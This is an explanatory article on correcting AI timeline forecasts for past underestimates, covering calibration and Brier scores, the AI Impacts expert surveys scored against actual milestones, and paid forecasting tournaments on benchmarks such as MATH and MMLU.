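# Correcting AI timelines for past underestimates of progress

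## What an AI timeline is and what it means to correct one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or influence. Forecasters usually give a probability to each of many possible arrival dates, and together these probabilities are called a timeline distribution. Much of the debate concerns transformative AI, which means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Surveys of researchers more often cover high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

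Nobody can score forecasts of transformative AI until it arrives, but people can score forecasts of nearer milestones (specified achievements, such as writing a passable school essay) and of results on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Researchers have been collecting such forecasts since 2016, and many proved too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what people had expected. Superforecasters, who were accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments (mostly on geopolitics), were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and for the most part only the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. Some people infer from records like this that estimates for transformative AI are also too late, and that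 forecasters should move them earlier.

### Reading a timeline distribution

The table below gives an invented example. The middle column shows one forecaster's cumulative probability that transformative AI will have arrived by the end of each year.

| By the end of | Original forecast | Every date moved five years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 15% | 30% |
| 2035 | 30% | 50% |
| 2040 | 50% | 60% |
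| 2045 | 60% | 70% |
| 2050 | 70% | 75% |
| 2100 | 90% | about 90% |

The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. In the middle column, it is the end of 2040. This forecaster gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 and a 70% chance of not arriving by then, so its absence at that point would not show that the forecaster had made a mistake. The column stops at 90% because the forecaster gives a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never.

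The right-hand column shows one simple correction, which moves the median date to 2035. The probability by 2035 rises from 30% to 50%, but the probability by 2100 hardly changes because the curve is almost flat by then.

Published distributions take more care to read. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercial system that can outdo a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all useful non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system would exist before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Those dates are conditional. Multiplying through by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall 50%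 mark falls some years after the headline date of 2050. (The arithmetic is rough, because it combines the medians of two separate answers.)

The event a timeline forecasts matters as much as the date. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead gave an 80% chance of an "automated coder" by January 2035. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The expert panel's figure for AGI by the same date is below 20%. But Halstead was forecasting a narrower achievement and assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so most of the gap may not come from greater optimism.

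### Misses, bias and the weather

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely occur. In the standard example, from meteorology, Brier (1950) compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It rained 29% of the time when the stated chance was between 40 and 59%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

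Recalibration means adjusting new forecasts by a rule estimated from the errors of old ones. The proposal to move AI timelines earlier is a form of recalibration, but it is harder to carry out than recalibrating weather forecasts. Someone who forecasts rain for the next six hours soon has many past results to use in correcting the next rain forecast. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so forecasts of its date have to be corrected using the results of forecasts about other events.

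The Brier score is the usual measure of forecast accuracy. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines it as the mean squared difference between each forecast probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a person who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

A Brier score squares each error, so it doesn't show whether forecasts were too slow or too fast, and the argument about timelines depends on that direction. A systematic underestimate means that forecasts are too slow on average, rather than scattered in both directions. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives an example of scattered errors. In July 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, forecast the best scores any AI system would reach by June 30, 2023 on MATH, a set of problems from school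 mathematics contests, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic and professional subjects. The MATH result landed at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so his median forecast was slightly too fast. The MMLU result landed at the 66th percentile, so his median was too slow. Both results were well within the range he expected. This pair shows no systematic underestimate to correct, though two forecasts are too few to rule out a bias.

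Forecasters can also be badly calibrated without leaning toward early or late dates. Eli Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* reviews two years of forecasting on several public platforms. Lifland found that when a question asked for a date or a quantity, the answer fell too often in the part of the range Lifland had thought least likely. A wider distribution corrects for this. In 2026 Halstead, who now works with Lifland at the AI Futures Project, made this kind of change to a model whose forecast seemed too confident, lowering the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Widening a distribution like this one can lower the probability of early arrival, so correcting only for overconfidence may produce a later timeline.

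All of this scoring depends on resolution, which means settling a forecasting question by its written rules. Steinhardt's questions were settled by the highest credibly claimed score on a fixed test, which is easy to look up. The Forecasting Research Institute will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panelists agree that it exists. That rule gives a date, but the panel might not agree until well after AGI arrives.

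### Learning about AI, and learning about forecasts

People change their AI timelines for many reasons, and most of these changes are not corrections in the sense used here. Early in 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. Most of the reasons he gives in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) concern the AI systems themselves. For instance, the systems were finishing software projects that would take a person months, and developers seemed about to use much more computing power in training.

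Greenblatt also mentions updating simply because "things have gone faster than I expected". This may mean that AI is further along than Greenblatt had expected, so less progress remains to be made. It could also mean that Greenblatt's way of forecasting underestimates the pace of progress, in which case the new forecast is suspect too. Only an update for the second reason corrects for past underestimates, and someone who updates for both reasons risks counting the same surprise twice.

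Corrections from a track record can also lengthen a timeline. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and Daniel Kokotajlo compared events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress that their group had published, and judged that the world was moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. Kokotajlo's rule for revising forecasts is to write down a concrete trajectory, wait, measure how fast the world is following it, and stretch or shrink the rest of the trajectory to match. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in the middle of 2027.

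### The argument from past errors

Written out in steps, the case for moving timelines earlier runs as follows.

1. Past forecasts of AI milestones were too slow.
2. The errors that people count are representative of AI forecasts in general.
3. The same error affects forecasts of transformative AI.
4. Current forecasts have not already corrected for it.
5. So current timeline distributions should move earlier.

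Some forecasts have underestimated AI progress by a wide margin. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper described the best-known case in their newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2023. Superforecasters in a 2021 contest expected the best AI system of June 2022 to score about 13% on the MATH benchmark, but it scored 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%.

It is harder to show that such cases are typical. Cotra and Piper themselves note that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 erred in both directions. Progress in language and programming came sooner than they expected, and progress in game-playing and robotics came later. Scott Alexander reviewed the survey's 32 milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in Asterisk, and concluded that overall the researchers had got the pace "just right". An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, studied a tournament with cash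 prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus. The analyst found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications, so a person who remembers only the benchmarks would have a lopsided picture of the forecasters' errors.

How much missed milestone forecasts should change a timeline for transformative AI depends on why they failed. Lifland, who also badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, blamed overlooking how many easy improvements were available once interest in language models surged, and giving too little weight to how quickly scores on new language benchmarks tend to rise. The first mistake could distort a forecast of almost any kind of AI, but a forecaster could correct the second, which is specific to benchmarks, without changing their view of transformative AI at all. Lifland admitted to being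 confused about how to update a timeline after a surprising benchmark result, and called the method then in use, an intuitive adjustment for how surprising the result felt, "very brittle".

The step where evidence changes fastest is checking whether forecasters have already made the correction. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 were much better than those for 2022. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for 2025 clearly failed only on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where they were 20 percentage points too low. Todd reports fixing two specific errors by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards. If people's timelines already include corrections like these, adding another for the same errors would overshoot.

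Yet forecasters who expected very rapid progress have since underestimated it. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to infer that AI was already speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical pace (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. This is a single surprise, and it rests on an estimate with wide error bars, but the forecasters had been tracking their own errors closely.

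Another argument, which doesn't rely on a track record, is that anyone who expects to shorten their timeline later should do so now. It is based on conservation of expected evidence, a rule of probability under which a coherent person's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing new evidence.

### An exchange from 2022

An exchange in the comments under Lifland's retrospective shows both attitudes to the record. One reader reasoned that since all the forecasts seemed to have underestimated the speed of progress, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected. The reader also proposed relying less on detailed personal models of AI, which kept failing, and more on how long hard technical problems have generally taken to solve. An admittedly sketchy collection of such problems suggested a median of about 35 years, which the reader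 would shorten because machine learning was moving quickly.

Lifland answered that one should not update too strongly on a few data points. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that forecasters had overestimated progress. Lifland thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to strongly outweigh that finding. Lifland could have added that the same wave of work on language models raised scores on both benchmarks, so the two misses are closer to one observation than to two.

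The two people disagreed less than this suggests. Lifland had already shortened the timeline, partly because of the MATH result and partly after reading Kokotajlo's work. The old distribution gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The new one gave it about 20% by 2036, with a median near 2050. That was 28 years away, sooner than the reader's 35 years before any adjustment for the speed of machine learning. They disagreed about how much a handful of surprises should count, and so how large a correction to make.

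Lifland's views have changed a lot since then. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65%. The largest single influence on this forecast was METR's report on how fast AI is advancing now, and the forecast could still turn out to be wrong, so it doesn't prove that the reader who wanted the bigger correction was right.

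## Surveys of AI researchers compared with what happened

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. In each round, AI researchers forecast when AI will reach the same list of milestones, which includes high-level machine intelligence and several dozen narrower tasks, from folding laundry to winning a mathematics competition. AI systems have since done many of these tasks, so the researchers' forecasts can be compared with what happened.

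The 2016 survey's forecasts held up well when people first checked them, in 2023. The 2022 survey's forecasts were already doing badly by then, even though respondents had answered the same questions with six more years of evidence.

### The respondents and the questions

Grace's team surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 it invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 responded, a response rate of 21%. The 2022 survey used the same conferences and received 738 responses (17%). For 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal. It found email addresses for 20,066 authors, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 1,580 respondents to the December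 2024 survey.

People who worry about AI might be more willing to answer a survey about it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace explains that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", partly to avoid this. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, and they tend to expect HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

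A milestone in the survey is met when a task becomes feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab chooses to. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimate the probability that it will be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In the 2023 round, each person answered for only four tasks, so each task received about 250 forecasts.

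Every respondent thus supplies three points on a curve. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe fitting a gamma distribution (a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters) to each person's three points and then averaging the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's fitted probability that a task will be feasible within t years, the combined forecast of n people is

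F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The reported date is the year in which the combined curve, F(t), reaches 50%, which can differ from the median respondent's answer. In 2016, the median answer for HLMI among people who gave a number of years was 40 years, or 2056, but the combined curve reached 50% in 2061. For the automation of all jobs, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists a median answer of 100 years, while the combined curve took 120 years to reach 50%. Each difference comes partly from averaging the curves and partly from mixing the two forms of the question. Adamczewski points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that fitting and combining the curves both take judgement.

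*Forecasting AI Progress* reports that machine learning researchers in a separate 2019 survey expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks from their 2022 and 2023 rounds with 2016, and found later predicted dates for 15 and earlier ones for three. AI advanced quickly between 2019 and 2022, so it is hard to see how progress alone could have pushed the dates back.

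### Scoring the 2016 milestones

In a post for AI Impacts, Levermore (2023) scored all 32 of the 2016 tasks as of February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. A task passed if some AI system had publicly done it by then. Because a task counts as feasible if a lab could finish it within a year, Levermore allowed a year for the work and tested the forecasts for the first five and a half years.

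Levermore used only the answers from people who gave a number of years, and rounded each forecast down to the nearest stated probability. If the median answers gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, Levermore treated the forecast for February 2023 as 10%. Levermore also used 10% for tasks with a lower chance.

Levermore judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, while the forecasts implied about 9. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. When Levermore made every forecast date 1.2 times more distant, the score worsened to 0.25, and when he made every date 1.2 times closer, it worsened to 0.24. With a factor of 1.5, the scores were about 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. On this evidence, someone correcting the 2016 forecasts in early 2023 would have left them unchanged.

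The test is rough, though. Respondents like round numbers, and 13 of the 32 tasks had their 10% mark at exactly five years. Making the dates 1.2 times more distant moves all 13 marks past the cut-off at once, so the score jumps for reasons that have little to do with the pace of AI. A score of 0.21 is also not impressive in itself, because giving every task the same 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.21 as well (although nobody knew that share in 2016).

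Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, got a score of 0.31, and cautiously concluded that the researchers had some idea of which parts of AI would move fastest. But Levermore shuffled the forecasts only once. The average score over all possible shuffles, with the same rounding, is about 0.27, so the researchers' advantage over chance was smaller than that one shuffle suggests.

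In Asterisk, Scott Alexander used a simpler method, comparing the median date for each task with the year AI first did it. He counted six tasks as earlier than the median date and six as later. The printed dates give six early and eight late, so he seems to have treated a miss of a year or less as on time. On either count, there is no sign that the researchers generally underestimated the speed of progress. By 2023, there was only one task that AI had not done by the date the researchers gave it a 90% chance of success, which was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

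### Why the errors balanced

In Levermore's table, the researchers gave seven tasks at least an even chance but less than 90%, and three of them happened. The four that did not were beating the best StarCraft players, beating the best Angry Birds players, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. The calculation used a 10% chance for another 24 tasks, and six of those happened. They were making a new video of a scene from a different angle, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, explaining moves in a computer game, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. These six tasks account for about 70% of the total penalty in the Brier score.

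Cotra and Piper noted this pattern, and the errors cancelled because of the mix of tasks on the list. Eleven of the 32 tasks involve games or robots. If Grace's team had included more tasks about office work and fewer about video games, researchers with the same beliefs would have appeared to underestimate progress. Anyone applying the result to transformative AI therefore has to decide how much folding laundry should count relative to writing software.

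The late half of the tally is also less certain than the early half. A public demonstration proves that AI can do a task, but a task may remain undone because no well-funded lab has tried it. Levermore acknowledges this and says the count of 10 is probably conservative. For example, a lab with a very large budget has little to gain from winning at Angry Birds. Some tasks also have conditions that exclude well-known achievements. Programs already beat the best human players of Go, but the survey's version limits training to about 50,000 games, roughly as many as a top player has played.

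Other features of the scoring work in the opposite direction or have an unclear effect. In 2023, a task with a median date of 2026 could count as early but not yet as late, which inflates the number of early arrivals. Levermore also scored only the people who were asked for a number of years. People asked for probabilities over fixed periods tend to forecast slower progress. For writing a top-forty song, for example, the first group gave a 50% chance within ten years, while the second gave 27.5% for the same period. Including both groups would have meant scoring a slower set of forecasts.

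Levermore and Alexander counted the same ten tasks as done by AI. Alexander also counted an eleventh, writing a high school history essay that would get high marks. Levermore had rejected the essay in February 2023, about three months after the release of ChatGPT. This disagreement makes little difference to the total, but it decides whether the researchers' median date for the essay, 2023, was exactly right or AI had yet to do the task.

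### The later rounds

The 2022 respondents did much worse. Alexander identified nine tasks that AI had done by 2023, all of them before the median date predicted in 2022. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being done so early. The true number of tasks done by 2023 may be higher. When scoring the 2016 round, Alexander dated new video angles to 2021 and speech transcription to 2022, but the table for the 2022 round lists both as not yet done.

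In several of these errors, respondents gave future dates for things AI had already done. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat human poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion. Grace's team kept poker on the list in 2022 to match the 2016 version, and the median respondent expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Respondents also gave 2025 for grouping unfamiliar objects and for writing simple Python code, which AI had done in 2021.

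Perhaps people who saw an old achievement on a list of future ones assumed they had misunderstood the question. ChatGPT provides a fairer test, because it came out about three months after the survey ended. Alexander's judges ruled that it met five milestones nobody had met before, which the respondents had expected to take four, five, five, nine and ten years.

Alexander thinks many respondents answer according to how hard a task sounds, so a task that sounds moderately hard gets "five to ten years" whatever year they are asked. The change in forecasts fits this explanation. From 2016 to 2022, the typical milestone's median date moved three years later, about half of the six years it would have moved if respondents had kept giving the same number of years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because progress happened to match the dates this habit produced.

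It would also mean that moving the dates earlier fixes only part of the problem. In the 2022 round, Alexander found a correlation of just 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon researchers expected AI to do each task and how soon it did. Subtracting five years from every predicted date would not change that correlation.

The 2023 round took place almost a year after ChatGPT appeared, and the respondents changed their milestone dates only modestly. The dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier on average; 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later.

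The table below compares forecasts from 2016 and 2022 with what happened. Outcomes up to 2023 use Alexander's dates, and those from 2026 are inferred from results that Todd reports.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | First done | How clear the outcome is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | Clear; all three of Alexander's judges agreed |
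| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 | Fairly clear; Levermore also counted it |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | Fairly clear; Levermore also counted it |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 | Doubtful; Alexander's tables conflict |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 | Subjective; depends on what "good" means |
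| Write a high school history essay that gets high marks | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | Levermore had rejected it in February 2023 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 | Clear that no system had; a lab might have been able to |
| Beat the best players of StarCraft | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 | Depends on a rule that AI must play from video of the screen |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 | Fairly clear |
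| Match the top entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | By late 2026 | Inferred from success on harder problems |
| Prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By October 2026 | Clear for the proofs; the task also includes thinking of the theorems |

By 2023, AI had missed the dates that survey respondents forecast in 2016 for the Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry tasks. These forecasts were therefore too early, though it is still unclear by how much.

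In the mathematics rows, by contrast, AI succeeded decades before the median forecasts. By October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems, which is a good deal harder than a student competition. The 2016 forecast for theorems was still better than the 40-year gap between its median and the event suggests. The median answers gave a 10% chance of success by 2026, 50% by 2066 and 90% by 2106, so the researchers thought early success was unlikely but not absurd. For the Putnam competition the 10% date was 2031, and AI beat that by several years. Among 32 well-calibrated forecasts, about three should come true by their 10% date, so two results like these do not establish a bias on their own. The two may also not be independent, since both resulted from the same advances in mathematical reasoning.

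The 2022 respondents had brought the Putnam date forward by 24 years, to 2027, which turned out to be roughly right or a little late. That was unusually accurate for them, and it shows that a group can be badly wrong about the tasks nearest to completion and still do reasonably well on one that seemed far off.

Grace's team added new tasks to the 2023 survey, several of them in software. Two of these were building an entire payment processing website from scratch and fine-tuning an openly available language model without help. Respondents gave each at least a 50% chance of being feasible for AI by 2028. In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt observed that AI systems were finishing software projects that would take a person months, which suggests that the website was feasible at least two years before 2028. This is an inference from similar work, and it is limited evidence that respondents underestimated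 progress, because "at least 50% by 2028" is compatible with a fairly high probability by 2026.

The respondents were more doubtful about mathematics. They gave AI at least an even chance of doing 33 of the 39 tasks within ten years, but expected it to take much longer to prove publishable theorems. The December 2024 respondents expected AI to solve a famous open problem around 2054, and it solved one in 2026.

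These later rounds support correcting timelines more strongly than the 2016 round does. The forecasts for language and mathematics were all much too slow. But the clearest successes and failures still come from different kinds of task, and someone listing examples from memory in 2026 would probably think of mathematics before laundry.

### Every task and every job

The survey also includes direct questions about AI that can do everything people can do, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. The definition of HLMI refers to tasks, while for "full automation of labor" respondents give the date when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers.

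Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people (HLMI), they can presumably do every job better too (full automation). The forecast dates for the two should therefore be close together. In the 2023 round, however, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Even the 10% dates in 2023 were a decade apart, at 2027 and 2037.

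Most respondents were randomly assigned only one version of the question. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation. The gap between the two sets of answers therefore doesn't come from asking different kinds of researchers.

Respondents to the full automation question were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the time businesses take to adopt new technology should not have affected their answers. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists writing a review can read it that way, some respondents answering in a hurry may have done the same.

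Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but mention some differences between the questions that could matter. Before giving a date for HLMI, people read an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The full automation question has no such instruction, and before answering it, people give dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate may well choose a later date for all jobs.

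A third estimate is closer to the HLMI figure. Respondents stated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues extended that rate forward, ignoring any acceleration, and the median result was human-level performance in 19 years. Asking directly gave 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. The 19-year estimate only modestly supports the 2047 date, because it is for single areas of AI, and the last area to reach human level would take longer than a typical one.

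Forecasts also varied with the form of the answer. In 2023, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities for fixed years.

The researchers forecast HLMI for 2047 and full automation for 2116, although the two are almost the same event. That 69-year gap is larger than the misses on poker, Python and essays in the 2022 round. When a researcher's forecast for poker is eight years late, others can measure the error and try to correct it, but it is much less clear what to correct when the same community gives two such different dates. Anyone who wants to use the milestone record to move the forecast of human-level AI five years earlier must first choose which date to start from. Grace advises in the FAQ that the forecasts be treated as rough estimates, and Levermore warns that accuracy on near-term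 tasks may be little evidence of accuracy on distant ones.

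## Paid forecasting tournaments on AI benchmarks

Grace's team paid survey respondents for taking part, whether or not their forecasts were right. Forecasting tournaments pay for accuracy, and many of their questions concern benchmark scores, which are easier to verify than the quality of a history essay. People who think forecasters underestimate AI often cite two tournaments. Jacob Steinhardt commissioned one in August 2021, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the other, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in 2022.

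### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform where people earn money by forecasting well, and Open Philanthropy paid for it. Participants forecast the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four dates. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was about $20 per person per question.

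Participants gave a full probability distribution for each score, which lets readers judge a miss against the forecasters' own uncertainty. A result ten points above the central forecast is unremarkable if forecasters thought the score could land anywhere in a 40-point range, but it reflects a serious forecasting error if they were confident to within three points. The table shows the first year's results.

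| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the forecasters' 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | School mathematics contest problems | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images that an attacker has subtly altered | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

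Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, compared with the one in ten expected from well-calibrated forecasters. Both were on tests of language models. Progress on video was only slightly faster than the central forecast, and progress on resisting altered images was slower. Steinhardt found that combination worrying because robustness to attack is a safety property.

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. AI reached roughly the 2025 figure three years early. Even those forecasts had seemed bold to Steinhardt, who wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. People also had reason to be cautious, because the benchmark's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got bigger and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

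The whole jump came from one paper, in which Google reported the score of a model called Minerva. Cotra and Piper point out in Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* that Google published it one day before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was about 7%. If Google had waited two more days, the question would probably have settled near 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the forecasters would then have underestimated the 2023 score, because Minerva's result would have counted towards that year, for which they had originally expected 21%.

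Measuring the error in percentage points also exaggerates how lopsided the forecasts were. A record score can't fall, and the record was already 6.9%, so a forecast of 12.7% could be too high by at most about six points but too low by as much as 87. The biggest misses on any new and difficult benchmark will therefore be underestimates, even if forecasters are too high as often as they are too low. A fairer measure is where the result fell in the forecasters' distribution, and the MATH forecast still missed badly on that measure.

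### Whether the forecasters were any good

Twenty dollars is a small incentive, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter for some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought this limit might account for the miss on MMLU, and gave a 40% chance that without it the result would have fallen inside the 90% range Lifland entered. But Lifland was about 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above the 95th percentile.

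Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast of 2026 MATH scores from Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record and a particular interest in AI. The group could draw any distribution it liked. It gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score above 50.3% by 2026, but AI reached that score in 2022. So better pay and better software would probably not have prevented the error on MATH.

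Forecasts of MATH scores may have been too low partly because forecasters overestimated the difficulty of the test, which is a different mistake from underestimating how fast AI was improving. A reader of Cotra and Piper's article downloaded the problems and found that many, perhaps most, were routine once one knew the method. Computer science students had scored between 40% and 90%, which made the benchmark sound very hard, but they had an hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand.

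### The second year

Hypermind took forecasts for June 2023 until mid-August 2022, after Minerva's results were public. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell within the forecasters' range. They missed badly again on MMLU, where OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%, far outside their distribution. Their median forecast in July 2022 had been 72.5%. Steinhardt said publicly at the time that this looked too low, since he estimated that just combining two existing methods would give 74.2%.

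In a comment on Steinhardt's review, *AI forecasting two years in*, a participant in both tournaments suggested two reasons for the underestimates. Hypermind's forecasters may have known less about AI than others, and the site displayed the current record next to the question, which could have pulled their estimates down towards it. This participant had declined to answer on MMLU after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did, so the forecasters were partly guessing at a result that already existed. An underestimate of that kind reflects secrecy at AI companies as well as wrong beliefs about the speed of research.

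Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were well calibrated. He had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether that was right too. For MATH, he had listed likely sources of improvement, such as better prompting and training on more mathematics, and could easily imagine them adding 14 points in total. Most did contribute. But he forgot that bigger models are usually trained on more data as well, an effect he later put at about two points. He also forgot that a new record-holder could be worse in some respect than the old one. GPT-4's additional training included much less mathematics than Minerva's, which he estimated lowered its score by one point.

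Steinhardt's good result on MATH also depended on the contest rules. The paper that set the record included another version of the system that scored about ten points higher but was trained on data the rules didn't allow. If that version had counted, his median would have been too slow instead of slightly too fast. Within weeks another team reported 84.3% using GPT-4 with a program that runs code, and readers disagreed about whether such a result should count. One said that a short script can solve many contest problems by trying every possible answer, so the score would no longer measure mathematical reasoning.

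People often overstate what this contest found. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes it as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress, but no group of AI experts had entered numerical forecasts for comparison in the first year. Steinhardt's evidence about the experts was his own surprise and what colleagues had told him. When he compared formal forecasts a year later, the experts had done fairly well, and he became more optimistic that they could forecast accurately with some training and the right incentives. He added that experts willing to register a forecast may be better forecasters than those who are not.

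### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The experts in that later comparison came from the XPT, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and other subjects between June and October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers wanted to learn whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds, and whether people who make accurate two-year forecasts also hold distinctive views about the rest of the century. They rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for persuasive written reasons.

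The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42% compared with 9%), and concern about advanced AI is common in that movement. The forecasts of the experts who finished may therefore be a poor guide to what AI researchers in general expected.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, including four about what AI systems could do. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

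| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The figures for the three benchmarks are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, since the probability of any exact score would be close to zero. If so, every outcome was in the faster half of both groups' distributions. The experts still treated most of these outcomes as real possibilities. Events with a 25% chance happen often, and the experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was barely an underestimate. Both groups were most surprised by the outcome for the Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians.

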